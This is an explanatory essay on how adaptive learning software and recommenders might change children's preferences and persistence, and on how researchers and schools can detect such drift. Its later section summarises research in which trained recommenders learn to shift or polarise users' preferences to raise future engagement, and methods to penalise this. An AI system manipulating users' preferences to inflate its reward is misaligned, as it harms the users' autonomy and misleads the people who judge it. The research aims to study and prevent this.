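# Adaptive learning software and children's motivation, persistence and preferences: how to find out whether the software changes them

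## What adaptive learning software does and what it might change in a child

Adaptive learning software uses a child's past responses to choose the next task, its difficulty or the help on offer. Most of it is used to practise skills such as sums, spelling, reading and typing more than to teach them for the first time. Some programs have reached national scale. Psychologists at the University of Amsterdam developed one of these, Math Garden, for arithmetic and reasoning. It had 714,000 users and collected about a million answers a day by the time of Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues' *Tracking with (Un)Certainty* (2020).

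Every such program has an objective, meaning the quantity that the software, or the team improving it, tries to raise. The objective may be learning, but often it is engagement (measured use, such as minutes, clicks, stories opened or return visits) or completion (the number or share of assigned or chosen units that a child finishes), because the software's logs record both every day, while measuring learning requires a test. A program tuned to raise engagement or completion could teach fractions well and also change what a child likes to work on, how long she keeps trying and whether she works without a reward. These changes might be improvements, but it is harder to test whether they happen at all than to test whether she learned fractions.

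### One session of fraction practice

Nora, a hypothetical ten-year-old, sits down to do fractions for twenty minutes. Most details in this example come from Math Garden, which includes a fractions game, but the hint button comes from other tutoring programs.

Before Nora types anything, the software holds a number for her ability and a number for the difficulty of each item, both on one scale. Her chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

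P(correct) = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

When the two numbers are equal, the chance of success is one half. Adaptive tests usually pick items near that point because those items give the most information about a person. But a child would then fail about half the questions. In *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach*, Hofman, Jansen and colleagues (2018) call this unacceptable for practice software. Math Garden instead aims for a 75% chance of success, which for Nora means an item about 1.1 units below her ability. The program picks at random among suitable items that she has not played recently.

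The item asks which is larger, 3/5 or 5/8. She answers, and her rating moves by a rule borrowed from chess:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how fast ratings change. If a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and K is 0.25, then a right answer on an item she has a 75% chance of getting right raises her rating by about 0.06, and a wrong answer lowers it by about 0.19. Three right answers and one wrong one on such items leave her rating exactly where it began. Each time, the item's difficulty rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Math Garden's actual scoring is a little more complicated because it also counts speed.

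The software shows Nora her speed as coins. An item with a twenty-second limit starts with twenty coins on the screen, and one disappears each second. If she answers correctly after eight seconds, she wins the remaining twelve. If she answers wrongly after five, she loses fifteen, which discourages fast guessing. She can use the coins to buy virtual flags and trophies. She can also press a question mark to swap the item for another without losing coins. Because the software matches difficulty to ability, strong and weak players earn coins at about the same rate, and the total depends on how often a child plays. Hofman and colleagues present this as encouragement for weaker pupils, but it also rewards children for playing.

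Suppose she is stuck on the next item, 1/4 + 2/3. The fraction tutor in *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (2024) has a hint button that shows her how to do the next step. In the algebra tutors of *Visualizing Intelligent Tutor Interactions for Responsive Pedagogy* (2024), asking for a hint lowers the software's estimate of her mastery, as a wrong answer does, but she never sees this. Newer systems have a language model write the help. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools, a model drafted tutoring messages and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

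When Nora stops, the software has a record of her answers and their timing, and her teacher can look up a report. The survey *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2018), following the researcher Kurt VanLehn, describes this process as an inner loop, which gives feedback and hints within a task, and an outer loop, which picks the next task. Developers usually run a third, slower loop around both, in which they study the pooled records, try a new version and keep it if it improves the measure they chose as their objective.

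### Adapting to ability and adapting to taste

Nora's fraction game adapts difficulty, while other software adapts content to what a child likes. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) treats these as separate forms of personalisation and studies the second in Freadom, an app of short illustrated stories for Indian children aged 3 to 12 who are learning to read English. Human editors used to choose the stories. In one section of the app, the researchers replaced the editors' choices with a model that uses many children's reading histories to predict how far a given child will get with each story, and lists the stories with the highest predictions first.

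The two forms give different reasons for suspicion. A difficulty algorithm responds to what Nora can do and doesn't take into account that she likes football. A taste algorithm uses her past choices to shape what she can easily pick next, so its recommendations affect the data it later receives. If Freadom's model learns that she opens animal stories, it will show her more of them, and her history will look even more like an animal lover's.

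Language models now make it easy to adjust difficulty and match a child's interests at the same time. For *Exploring Fraction Comprehension and Interest in Elementary Education Through AI-Powered Personalized Learning*, Holman (2024) built Mathbot on GPT-4 Turbo. It asks fourth- and fifth-graders about their hobbies, writes fraction problems around them and adjusts the difficulty as they work. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems* (Lan, 2026), models rewrote 600 problems from an online homework platform around 20 pupil interests. In one small group in *EDUMATH* (2025), eleven of twelve pupils preferred the word problems written for their interests. But a choice between two worksheets doesn't show whether a child who gets fraction problems about football all year becomes less willing to do plain ones. Holman measured interest in maths and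 found no significant change, but with 22 pupils, five lessons and no random assignment, the study could easily have missed one.

### What might change, in terms of one child

A *preference* is what a child tends to choose when several activities are on offer. For example, if Nora is offered a fraction game, a storybook and a box of building bricks on five free afternoons and chooses the bricks on four, she prefers the bricks.

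A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across settings. If Nora checks her work in maths, in spelling and when she weighs flour at home, she has a disposition to check. *Dispositions as Educational Goals* separates dispositions from skills because people can have a skill but no inclination to use it. Nora might know how to check a sum and never do it, and a test with instructions to check her work would not show this.

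*Persistence* means continuing to try at a task after difficulty or failure. Nora shows it when she gets the same puzzle wrong twice and tries a third method instead of pressing the question mark. *Intrinsic motivation* is readiness to do an activity for its own sake. Nora shows it when she carries on with fractions for another ten minutes even though the coins are off and nobody is checking. *Open-ended work* has no single right answer or fixed stopping point. Nora does this kind of work when she designs a board game about fractions and has to decide for herself when it is finished.

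*Drift* is a change in a child's preferences or dispositions that the software caused and that lasts outside it. Drift can be welcome or unwelcome. Suppose Nora spends 12 minutes of a free half-hour on her board game in September and 6 in June. Some or all of that fall might have happened anyway, because children change over a school year. Identifying drift therefore requires a *baseline*, the course her preferences or dispositions would have taken under a stated alternative. If similar children who practised on paper went from 12 minutes to 9, the baseline for June is 9, and the software can account for at most three of the six minutes. A different alternative, such as the same software without coins, would give another baseline and perhaps another answer, so any claim of drift must state the alternative it uses.

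In *How to Continue?*, Hilz, Guill and colleagues (2023) gave Math Garden to randomly chosen fifth-grade classes in northern Germany and made the other classes wait. Pupils' belief in their own ability at maths rose a little in the classes with the program and fell a little in the waiting classes. Without the waiting classes, the study would have missed the decline that the program may have prevented.

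Studies report such differences as an *effect size*, or *d*: the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual children are spread around the average. Suppose children who used the software later spend 12 minutes of a free half-hour on maths puzzles, children who did not spend 10, and the standard deviation is 8 minutes. Then

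d = (12 − 10) / 8 = 0.25

If the times follow a bell curve, the average child in the software group has a longer time than about 60% of the comparison group. With a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the same two-minute gap would give a d of 0.5. Researchers can use d to compare studies that used different scales, but readers can't tell from it whether a two-minute gap matters or lasts. The German result was 0.26 on a close variant of d, an effect Hilz and colleagues call small. About two fifths of the pupils had no final score on that measure, mostly because schools closed in March 2020.

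### Three changes that only look like drift

**She has learned the material.** Nora did forty fraction items a week in March and does five in May. She may have lost interest in fractions, or she may have finished them, because many programs move a pupil on once she reaches a set level of mastery. Faster learners therefore leave fewer attempts in the logs, and long runs of practice over-represent slower ones. This can change results substantially. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted a standard learning model to 26 sets of practice records from about 7,000 students, using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The estimated spread in how fast students learn rose by a median of 118%.

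Other numbers in the log are also easy to misread. Nora's success rate will stay near 75% however much she improves, because the algorithm keeps it there. Her rating is a better guide, but Hofman and colleagues (2020) warn that the rating scale stretches over the years, which makes ratings from different dates hard to compare. A clearer check is to offer her a topic she has not mastered. If she had simply finished with fractions, she should take to the new topic as readily as she once took to fractions.

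**The novelty has worn off.** A new program is exciting for a while. *Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* (2022) followed 756 Brazilian university students through a 14-week programming course, some with badges, avatars and a monster to fight, and some without. The extra activity that went with the game elements began to shrink after four weeks, then partly recovered between the sixth and tenth weeks. These students were adults, and those without the game elements took the course in an earlier year, so the exact timing may not carry over to ten-year-olds. The general warning still applies to schools. *The effect of E-homework on K-12 students' academic achievements*, a meta-analysis, notes that studies of under four weeks are more likely to pick up novelty effects. If somebody measures Nora's enthusiasm in week two and again in week eight,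 a fall may have more to do with the program no longer being new than with any change in her.

**The keener pupils have stayed while others left.** Suppose ten children spend 15 minutes a day on voluntary maths and another ten spend 5, so the average is 10. If the second ten stop logging in, the average among the remaining users rises to 15 even though no child has changed.

This risk is common, because most children use these programs far less than their makers intend. The German pupils had access to Math Garden for 20.7 weeks on average and practised in 4.6 of them. Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* reports that in a study of Khan Academy, the online exercise site, only 4.7% of pupils reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. A result that covers only those pupils describes an unusual group. Hilz's *Practicing with Educational Software* reports that pupils with more maths anxiety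 completed fewer tasks in a similar adaptive program, so a sample of regular users would show less maths anxiety than the class it came from.

The number of children who leave a study is a poor guide to how much their leaving biases the results. In *Personalized Multimodal Feedback Using Multiple External Representations* (2026), a study of high-school physics, 83% of the first cohort finished, and the finishers had scored higher at the start than those who left (d = 0.31). In the second cohort only 34% finished, yet the starting scores of the two groups barely differed (d = 0.03). In a study of motivation, researchers have to compare the starting motivation of leavers and stayers, and keep measuring children who have stopped using the software.

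### Where drift could come from, and how to look for it

Four features of the software could plausibly cause drift. Its content could narrow or widen a child's tastes, because she can come to like only what she encounters. Its rewards could teach her to work for coins, or could get her started on something that she then enjoys. Its help could shorten her struggle with a hard problem, particularly if she uses hints to get an answer without understanding it, as *Contextual factors affecting hint utility* describes. Its tasks, if they are short and well defined, could get her used to work that takes a minute and ends with a tick, and so make an essay feel endless.

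The search for drift starts with the software's objective. A team trying to increase daily minutes of use will make different design choices from a team trying to raise scores on a test three months later, so nobody can predict how the software might change Nora without knowing its team's objective. The next step is to write down a prediction that includes the direction of the change, for example that giving Nora coins for frequent play will leave her less willing to do fractions once the coins are gone.

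Researchers should decide which changes would count as harm before they see any data. Schools change dispositions on purpose, often rightly, and people who have already seen a result will be tempted to fit their standard to it. Researchers then have to observe what Nora does outside the software, with a free half-hour or an unfamiliar puzzle, because the logs cover only what she does inside it. They also need a comparison group as a baseline, ideally by giving the software to some classes at random, as the German study did. Trials of this kind have mostly measured test scores, and Hilz and colleagues found few that measured motivation.

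The last step is to correct the problem, which also tests the diagnosis. If coins caused the change in Nora, then switching them off in some classes and leaving them on in others should make the two groups diverge. If the groups don't diverge, either something else caused the change or it has lasted after the coins were removed, and the developers need to find out which before they redesign anything.

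## Establish what the software is built to maximise

There are three places to look for what the software is built to maximise: the scoring rule inside the algorithm, the measures the team uses to judge product tests, and the usage targets the company gives to teachers. One product can have a different objective in each. A company will probably say that its software is for learning, and the answer may be sincere, but the objective may still be something else.

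### The scoring rule

Agrawal and colleagues published the rule behind Freadom's story recommendations. A story scored 1.0 if the child finished it, 0.5 if she started it but did not finish, 0.3 if she only viewed its description, and 0 if she passed over it for another. Each child's list held the 15 stories with the highest predicted scores.

The algorithm made the predictions by *matrix factorisation*. Imagine a table with a row for each child and a column for each story. Most cells are empty, because no child has met most of the stories. The method gives every child a short list of numbers and every story a list of the same length, then adjusts all the numbers until they reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. The same numbers then yield a prediction for each empty cell:

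predicted score = σ(match + child's keenness + story's popularity + constant)

The algorithm calculates the match by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The symbol σ stands for the S-shaped curve in the fraction game's formula, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose Nora's list is (1.0, −0.5) and the other terms are zero. A story with the list (0.8, 0.2) has a match of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and a predicted score of 0.67. A story with the list (−0.6, 0.4) has a match of −0.8 and a predicted score of 0.31. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, but one of them might end up separating funny stories from serious ones, or long ones from short ones.

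Length could matter a good deal under this rule. Take two invented stories. Of the children who see the long one, 40% finish it, 30% only start it and 10% only view it. For the short one the figures are 80%, 10% and 5%. Their average scores are

long: 0.40 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.58

short: 0.80 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.865

The short story ranks first, though nobody set out to favour short stories. The order depends entirely on what the team chose to count. If the long story takes twelve minutes and the short one three, and the team instead counts only minutes spent on finished stories, the long one ranks first, with an expected 4.8 minutes against 2.4.

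To test the system, the researchers randomly assigned 7,750 users to the editors' choices or the algorithm's for two weeks in the summer of 2021. They included only users with at least 60 past story interactions, about 15% of the total, because the method needs a long history. Among those who opened the app, total engagement was 60% higher with the algorithm in the personalised section (standard error 17 percentage points) and 14% higher across the whole app (standard error 7). Allowing two standard errors either way for chance, the true overall gain could be anywhere from nothing to 28%. The 60% increase was also from a low base. The average score in the personalised section was 0.28 points per child with the editors' choices and 0.45 with the algorithm's, both equivalent to less than one half-read story over the two weeks.

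The trial did not measure learning. Agrawal and colleagues say they settled for engagement because learning is hard to measure accurately and the results come in slowly. Stones2Milestones, the company behind Freadom, assumes that more reading in the app helps children reach their educational goals. The trial did not test this assumption, though it is plausible for a child with few English books at home.

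The trial also showed no sign of a shift to short stories. Children with personalised recommendations finished 78% more stories in that section, and their estimated reading time there was 87% higher, so the stories they finished were if anything slightly longer. But the times are the company's rough estimates, and a preference for short stories might take more than two weeks to form. The comparison also could not test the effect of one feature, because both groups had it. Once a child started a story, the section stopped listing it for the following days, so a child who stopped halfway through a long story would not find it there the next day.

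Even a published formula can mislead. The CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit, runs free online science courses for middle and high schools. When a pupil answers a question wrongly, its software picks a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or some other help before she tries again. As Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, recount, the designers wanted to promote knowledge and engagement but could observe neither directly, so the team scored each piece of help as

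0.4 × correct on second try + 0.6 × ability estimate for the whole session

On one question about proteins in cell membranes, 77% of pupils who saw a lesson paragraph got the second try right, against 69% of those who saw a hint about the prefix "mono-". But the pupils who saw the hint did better over the whole session. A rule that counted only the second try would pick the paragraph, while the combined rule picks the hint. The session difference for this one question could be due to chance, but the researchers found the same trade-off across 178 biology questions where the type of help made a detectable difference to ability. Choosing help to maximise success on the second try gave an estimated 67% success on that try and an average ability of 0.25, while choosing it to maximise ability gave 61% and 0.33.

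Those 178 were only 13% of the biology questions studied. Wherever the data could not show that the option with the highest combined score was really better, the system used second-try results alone. This is statistically sound, because second-try results are much less noisy. But a school that read only the formula would think that performance over the session always counted for more.

### The measures that decide product tests

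A team can optimise for minutes of play even if its algorithm doesn't use them. Suppose Nora's fraction game aims for a 75% chance of success and its developers try 85% in an A/B test, which gives a random group of users the new version and the rest the old one. Children with the new version play two minutes longer, so the team keeps it. The next month it tries shorter rounds and keeps those for the same reason. After a year of such decisions, the team has tuned the game for minutes. Freadom's trial also served as a product test. Its main outcome was engagement, and afterwards the company gave the new system to all eligible users.

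Duolingo, the language-learning app, has described how its own measure went wrong. It first counted completed sessions. A learner with fifteen minutes to spare could complete five easy sessions or three harder ones, so the count favoured short, easy work, much as in the invented Freadom example. Total learning time was no better, because a small group of very active learners dominated it. The company then aimed to raise the share of learners who spend at least fifteen minutes a day, and later settled on roughly this:

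time spent learning well = minutes on the main path + 0.5 × minutes on other lessons

The main path is where learners meet new material. When the company tested shorter lessons, hoping people would do more of them, the new measure fell. The same change might well have looked like a success under the old count of sessions. But the new measure still counts every minute on the path equally, whatever the learner gets out of it.

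*An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week randomised test in which the choice of measure determined which recommendation method did best. The test involved about 5,700 learners using an app that teaches beginners the Muslim prayer. Recommendations based on the habits of similar users produced 6.2 sessions per learner and a mastery score of 0.39, while a fixed sequence written by the app's team produced 5.6 sessions and a mastery score of 0.46. A company that wanted return visits would therefore keep the recommendations based on similar users, even though the fixed sequence had the higher mastery score. The differences in mastery may not be reliable, because the researchers did not establish that they were statistically significant. Mastery was also measured by a learner's best results on the app's quizzes, so the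 fixed sequence could have scored higher just by leading people to more quizzes.

Khan Academy now uses learning as one of the measures that decide which changes it keeps. Between October 2025 and April 2026 it ran about 20 substantive tests on Khanmigo, its AI tutor. One main measure was whether a pupil, after tutoring, solved the next problem on the same skill without help. The team keeps a version if the estimated probability of an improvement is above 95% and no "guardrail" measure, such as how often the tutor gives away answers, gets worse. Giving the tutor a summary of the pupil's recent work raised success on the next problem by 3.4%. The team also kept a change that had no clear effect on next-problem success because it made replies slightly faster, so speed is part of the objective too. Because the next problem comes minutes later, this measure tests learning only over a short period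 and provides almost no information about persistence.

### The targets given to teachers

Nora may feel the objective most directly through her teacher. Zearn, a maths platform, suggests that school leaders aim for every pupil to sign in each week, with weekly goals of 90 minutes and three lessons per pupil. Teachers can follow each child's progress towards the lesson goal in Zearn's *Pace Report*. DreamBox, another maths program, sets a goal of five completed lessons a week, and its youngest users can click on their avatar to see how many they have done. Curriculum Associates' *Setting the Record Straight on i-Ready* recommends 30 to 49 minutes of i-Ready lessons per subject per week.

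A child might meet a minutes target by leaving a lesson open, or a lessons target by hurrying. A worksheet for i-Ready teachers from Curriculum Associates (2023) pairs the minutes with a pass rate of at least 70%, which makes idling less useful, and the range of minutes has an upper end. But it also advises teachers to "use trackers and create incentives". A teacher who follows that advice might offer a prize for minutes even if the software has no prizes.

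Companies justify such targets with evidence that pupils who meet them do better. *Impact of Zearn Math on Student Achievement* (Huang, Khanani and Walters, 2025) matched about 7,500 consistent users in Virginia with similar pupils who used Zearn little or not at all. Those who completed at least three lessons a week scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on state maths tests. But the researchers could match pupils only on recorded characteristics, and a child who finishes three lessons every week may also be more diligent or have a more organised teacher.

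Time may also be the wrong target. Miller (2026), in *Your Edtech Is Getting Used. But Is It Actually Working?*, describes a meta-analysis of the science program Penda Learning that covered more than 33,000 pupils. Effects were larger in schools where pupils had mastered more activities (with at least 80% accuracy), but time alone was not associated with better results. At Khan Academy, Yamkovenko, in *Why Khan Academy will be using “skills to proficient” to measure learning*, likewise found that pupils who reached proficiency in a larger proportion of skills scored higher on an outside maths test, regardless of time spent. Mastery also has a selection problem, because pupils who already know more will master more, but it is a closer measure of learning than minutes spent.

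### Why developers pursue use at all

A developer can reply that children learn nothing from software they don't use, and two Stanford trials show that low use is a serious problem. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, gave 355 pupils in grades 1 to 5 an AI reading tutor and at least two scheduled half-hour sessions a week. According to the provider, pupils typically begin to benefit at around 30 minutes of use a week. Among children who worked alone, 61% in one district and 53% in the other ever used the tutor, and average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week. The children who used it tended to be higher achievers.

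The researchers randomly assigned some pupils to work in small groups with a human tutor, who encouraged them but did not teach reading. These sessions left only about fifteen minutes for the software, but use still rose by about 1 minute a week in the first district, which might be chance, and by 4.4 minutes in the second. The children also read 71% more stories in the first district and 80% more in the second, where they read about two a week instead of one. Reading scores did not improve. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson said that this does not necessarily mean AI tutoring fails, because pupils never came close to using the software as much as they needed to.

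Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's chief executive, argued on the podcast Acquired that the hardest part of learning alone is staying motivated. He and his co-founder could not make themselves do their own thirty-minute lessons, so they cut the lessons to three minutes and added game elements. He said 80% of the app's American users had not been learning a language before.

This is a good argument for getting a child from two minutes a week to thirty, but it gives no reason to go from thirty to ninety, and it doesn't settle how to raise use. An encouraging adult and a streak (a count of consecutive days that resets when the child misses one) can both add minutes, but they might have different effects on whether the child keeps reading once they are gone. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) adds that when an algorithm sets the sequence of work, learners may follow it without considering alternatives.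 In that case, high engagement is weak evidence that a child has chosen the work.

### What to ask a supplier

In *Kristen's Corner Winter 2026* (Weiss, 2026), Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, advises districts to plan, before they adopt a tool, how they will judge it. That is also the time to ask what the software is built to maximise, because the school can still turn it down.

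- What does the algorithm score when it chooses the next task, how much does each event count, and what does it do when data are scarce? "It personalises learning" is not an answer. If the score consists only of clicks, starts and finishes, the algorithm is pursuing engagement or completion, whatever the brochure promises.
- Which measures decided your last few product tests? Ask for a version that raised use and that the team nevertheless dropped. A supplier that cannot name one is probably selecting for use.
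- How do you measure learning? Be wary if every measure comes from inside the software, with help available or only minutes after the lesson.
- What weekly target do you give teachers, and does it have an upper limit? It should worry a school if the only evidence compares heavy users with light ones, or if the target comes with advice to hand out prizes.
- Of all the children who had access, how many met the target? Results for regular users mean little without this figure.
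- When did you last change the scoring rule or the main measure? Without a dated record, a school that notices a change in its pupils in spring cannot tell which version they were using.
- Have you checked what children choose to do, or how long they persist, when the software is off? "No" is an honest answer and a common gap. A worse one is that rising use proves children love learning, because use would also rise if the software had taught them to prefer whatever it offers.

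## Predict how the choice of content could shift preferences

A program trained to increase clicks or completions can do so by getting better at finding what a child already likes, or by shifting the child's preferences towards what is easy to supply and predict. Training may favour the second even if nobody on the team has thought of it. The size of the shift depends mostly on how easily children's preferences change, which researchers know little about.

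### Puzzles and projects

Suppose Nora's program offers her a mixture of two-minute puzzles and week-long projects. Call her taste L, the logarithm of her odds of choosing a puzzle when the display holds as many puzzles as projects. At L = 0 the odds are even, and she picks a puzzle half the time. When the program shows her s puzzles for every project, her chance of picking a puzzle is

P(puzzle) = s × e^L / (s × e^L + 1)

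Suppose also that each choice moves L by 0.1 towards whatever she chose, perhaps because familiar work is easier to start. If the program shows three puzzles for every project, she first picks a puzzle with probability 0.75, so L rises by 0.1 with that probability and otherwise falls by 0.1, an average gain of 0.05. That gain makes her slightly more likely to pick a puzzle next time, so the next average gain is slightly larger. If L changes by the average amount each time, it reaches a little under 1.35 after 20 choices. Given one puzzle and one project, she would then pick the puzzle 79% of the time. If the program had instead shown equal numbers of puzzles and projects, the average gain would be zero and her average chance of picking the puzzle would stay at 50%.

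Now suppose that the program's objective is completion, and that Nora finishes 90% of the puzzles she picks and 50% of the projects. At the start, the even display gives a completion rate of 70%:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The display with three puzzles per project gives 80%:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80

A system rewarded only for completion of the next task will choose the second display because it makes her more likely to finish that task, and her preference will shift as a side effect. After 20 choices, she picks puzzles from that display 92% of the time and her completion rate is 87%, although she has become no better at finishing either kind of work. A system rewarded for completion over a whole term is also rewarded for this later rise in completion, so it has an additional incentive to shift her preference.

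The 0.1 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If each choice moved L by only 0.01, Nora would pick the puzzle about 53% of the time after 20 choices, a change too small for a teacher to notice.

### Training that hides or reveals the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of incentive in general. Their main example is a recommender, a system that chooses items such as news stories for each user. Its makers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It could become more accurate by making better predictions, but also by driving away users who are hard to predict or changing the interests of those who stay. They don't regard every such change as bad. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to change how people drive.

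Whether a system acts on the incentive depends partly on how its makers train it, and training it only on immediate reward does not reliably prevent it from doing so. Krueger and colleagues tested such training with a simple game in which one of two actions loses half a point now but gains a whole point on the next turn. Learners trained only on immediate reward should never choose that action, and ordinary ones almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop, training many learners in parallel and regularly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Learners in large groups then often chose the action, although each one's own training still used only the immediate reward. Q-learning, a standard training method, led to the same choice in three of five runs without an outer loop.

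In a toy model of news recommendation, the outer loop produced more accurate recommenders and faster, larger changes in users' interests. The experiment shows that a change in training can speed up a shift that was already possible, though this held only for recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. It can't show that news feeds change people, because the researchers had written a rule into the model that seeing a story always increases interest in its topic.

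Product testing could act as an outer loop in educational software, because it also keeps the versions with the best results. If a test lasts long enough for children's preferences to shift, a version that shifts them in a way that improves its results has an advantage. Preferences have plenty of time to shift during a term-long test, but almost none during a single session.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that plan ahead by design because they use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender changing a user's opinions or preferences as a means to more engagement later. Their test compares the system's recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect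 on preferences.

In their simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to at most 75%. The trained system used roughly the first quarter of the recommendations to identify a user's side. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the other side, which got few clicks. After that it showed articles from the user's own side, which by then got many more clicks. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, but not on centrists, because nothing in this model could polarise them. The school equivalent would be a program that assigns a few dull projects at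 the start of the school year because children who have done them click on puzzles more often for the rest of it.

The manipulative strategy earned only slightly more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it more worrying that training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. But the small difference also suggests that a company could give up the strategy without losing much, at least in a world this simple.

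### Estimating the shift before release

In both of these simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how users change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to learn the rules from records of what users saw and chose, and then predict the effect of a new recommender before anybody uses it.

They represent a user's preferences at one moment as a vector, a list of numbers u. Each item has a list x of the same length. The engagement the user gets from the item is the product of the two lists, the same calculation that gives the match in Freadom's formula:

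engagement = u · x

In the simulation, each list is a vector of two numbers with a fixed length of 1, so preferences and items are both directions on a circle. An item that points the same way as the user's preferences is worth 1, an item at right angles is worth 0, and an item that points the opposite way is worth −1.

Next comes the choice model, an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. The chance that a user picks item x is proportional to

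(share of x in the display) × e^(β × u · x)

The number β sets how consistently the user follows her preferences. At β = 0 she picks items in proportion to what is shown, and when β is high she nearly always picks what she likes best. The formula for Nora's puzzles is the case with two kinds of item, where L is β times the difference in value between a puzzle and a project.

Nobody can observe u directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer it. The network takes a user's past displays and choices and estimates a range of likely preferences for the next moment. The choice model uses these to predict the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit users' actual choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had the recommender produce a display, drew a choice from the predictions, added both to the history and repeated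 the process. Averaging many runs gives the expected change in the user's preferences over time.

The forecast then needs a baseline. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the way preferences would develop in people who could consider all the available content for themselves. In practice, they use the changes that occur under a recommender that picks content at random, which they call "natural preference shifts". They also use a cruder baseline, the user's initial preferences, under which any change counts against the system.

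Both standards go into a *penalised objective*. The system chooses its displays to maximise

value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by random-recommender preferences

All three terms measure the value of the same items, the ones the user picked from the system's displays. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two standards count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. A system can no longer score well just by shifting users toward preferences that are easy to satisfy, because the items it then shows them would have had little value under their earlier preferences or the ones they would have developed with random displays.

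The researchers generated 10,000 simulated histories of length 10, using 7,500 to train the network and 2,500 to test it. In the test, the network inferred preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules. The simulated users started with preferences near 130° on the circle. Users chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°, so a recommender could get the most engagement from users at 270°. With random displays, most users drifted towards 80°. Recommenders trained for long-run engagement without a penalty drove users to 270°, and those trained to look only one step ahead pushed users the same way, but less far.

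The researchers first trained and scored systems using the true rules, so that errors in the network would not affect the test of the objective. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Training | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-recommender preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
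| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-run training without the penalty scored highest by users' current preferences, at 7.49, but the items users ended up choosing were worth almost zero by their initial preferences. The penalty raised the score by initial preferences to 6.21 and lowered current engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is about 30%, and a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

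One-step training without a penalty scored 1.99 by initial preferences, better than −0.08 but far below the penalised systems. In this simulation, looking only one step ahead reduced the shift in preferences but did not prevent it.

The learned network, used in place of the true rules, overestimated the worst system, unpenalised long-run training, giving it a value of 1.28 by initial preferences when the true figure was −0.08. But it still ranked the penalised systems above the unpenalised ones, and a system trained with a penalty inside the learned network scored 5.61 by initial preferences under the true rules. A developer might therefore trust such a model to compare two designs before trusting it to estimate the size of a shift. Applying such a model to school records is part of monitoring.

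### Weak points in the argument

Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the incentive would show. They put the preferences that yielded the most reward at 270°, far from where users started, and they let what was displayed change users' preferences. If either had been different, long-run training might have done little harm. The simulation shows that the problem is possible and that the penalty can work, but it doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

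The choice model is also an assumption. Small errors in β did not matter much, and the researchers found that a worse choice model also predicted choices worse, so developers would have some warning. A harder problem is that different preferences can lead to the same choices. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. Nora might pick a puzzle because she likes puzzles, or because the bell rings in five minutes. A model that treats every choice as evidence of taste will record a preference for puzzles in both cases. The simulated users also had to pick something from every display, but a child can shut the laptop.

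A random recommender favors whatever its library has more of. If a program's library holds three puzzles for every project, random selection will show Nora about three puzzles for every project, which in the example takes her to 79%. A recommender that also took her to 79% would have caused no drift compared with random selection, but a shift of 29 percentage points compared with an even display. In school software, the people who fill the library may influence children's preferences more than the algorithm that picks from it.

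When the software shows puzzles and projects equally, the average stays at 50%, but individual children can still develop a preference. Some children pick a few more puzzles early on by chance, and each choice makes the next one of the same kind more likely. Under the example's rules, after 20 choices about 37% of children would be picking one kind of task at least 69% of the time. Some would favor puzzles and others projects, so a school that looked only at the class average would see no change.

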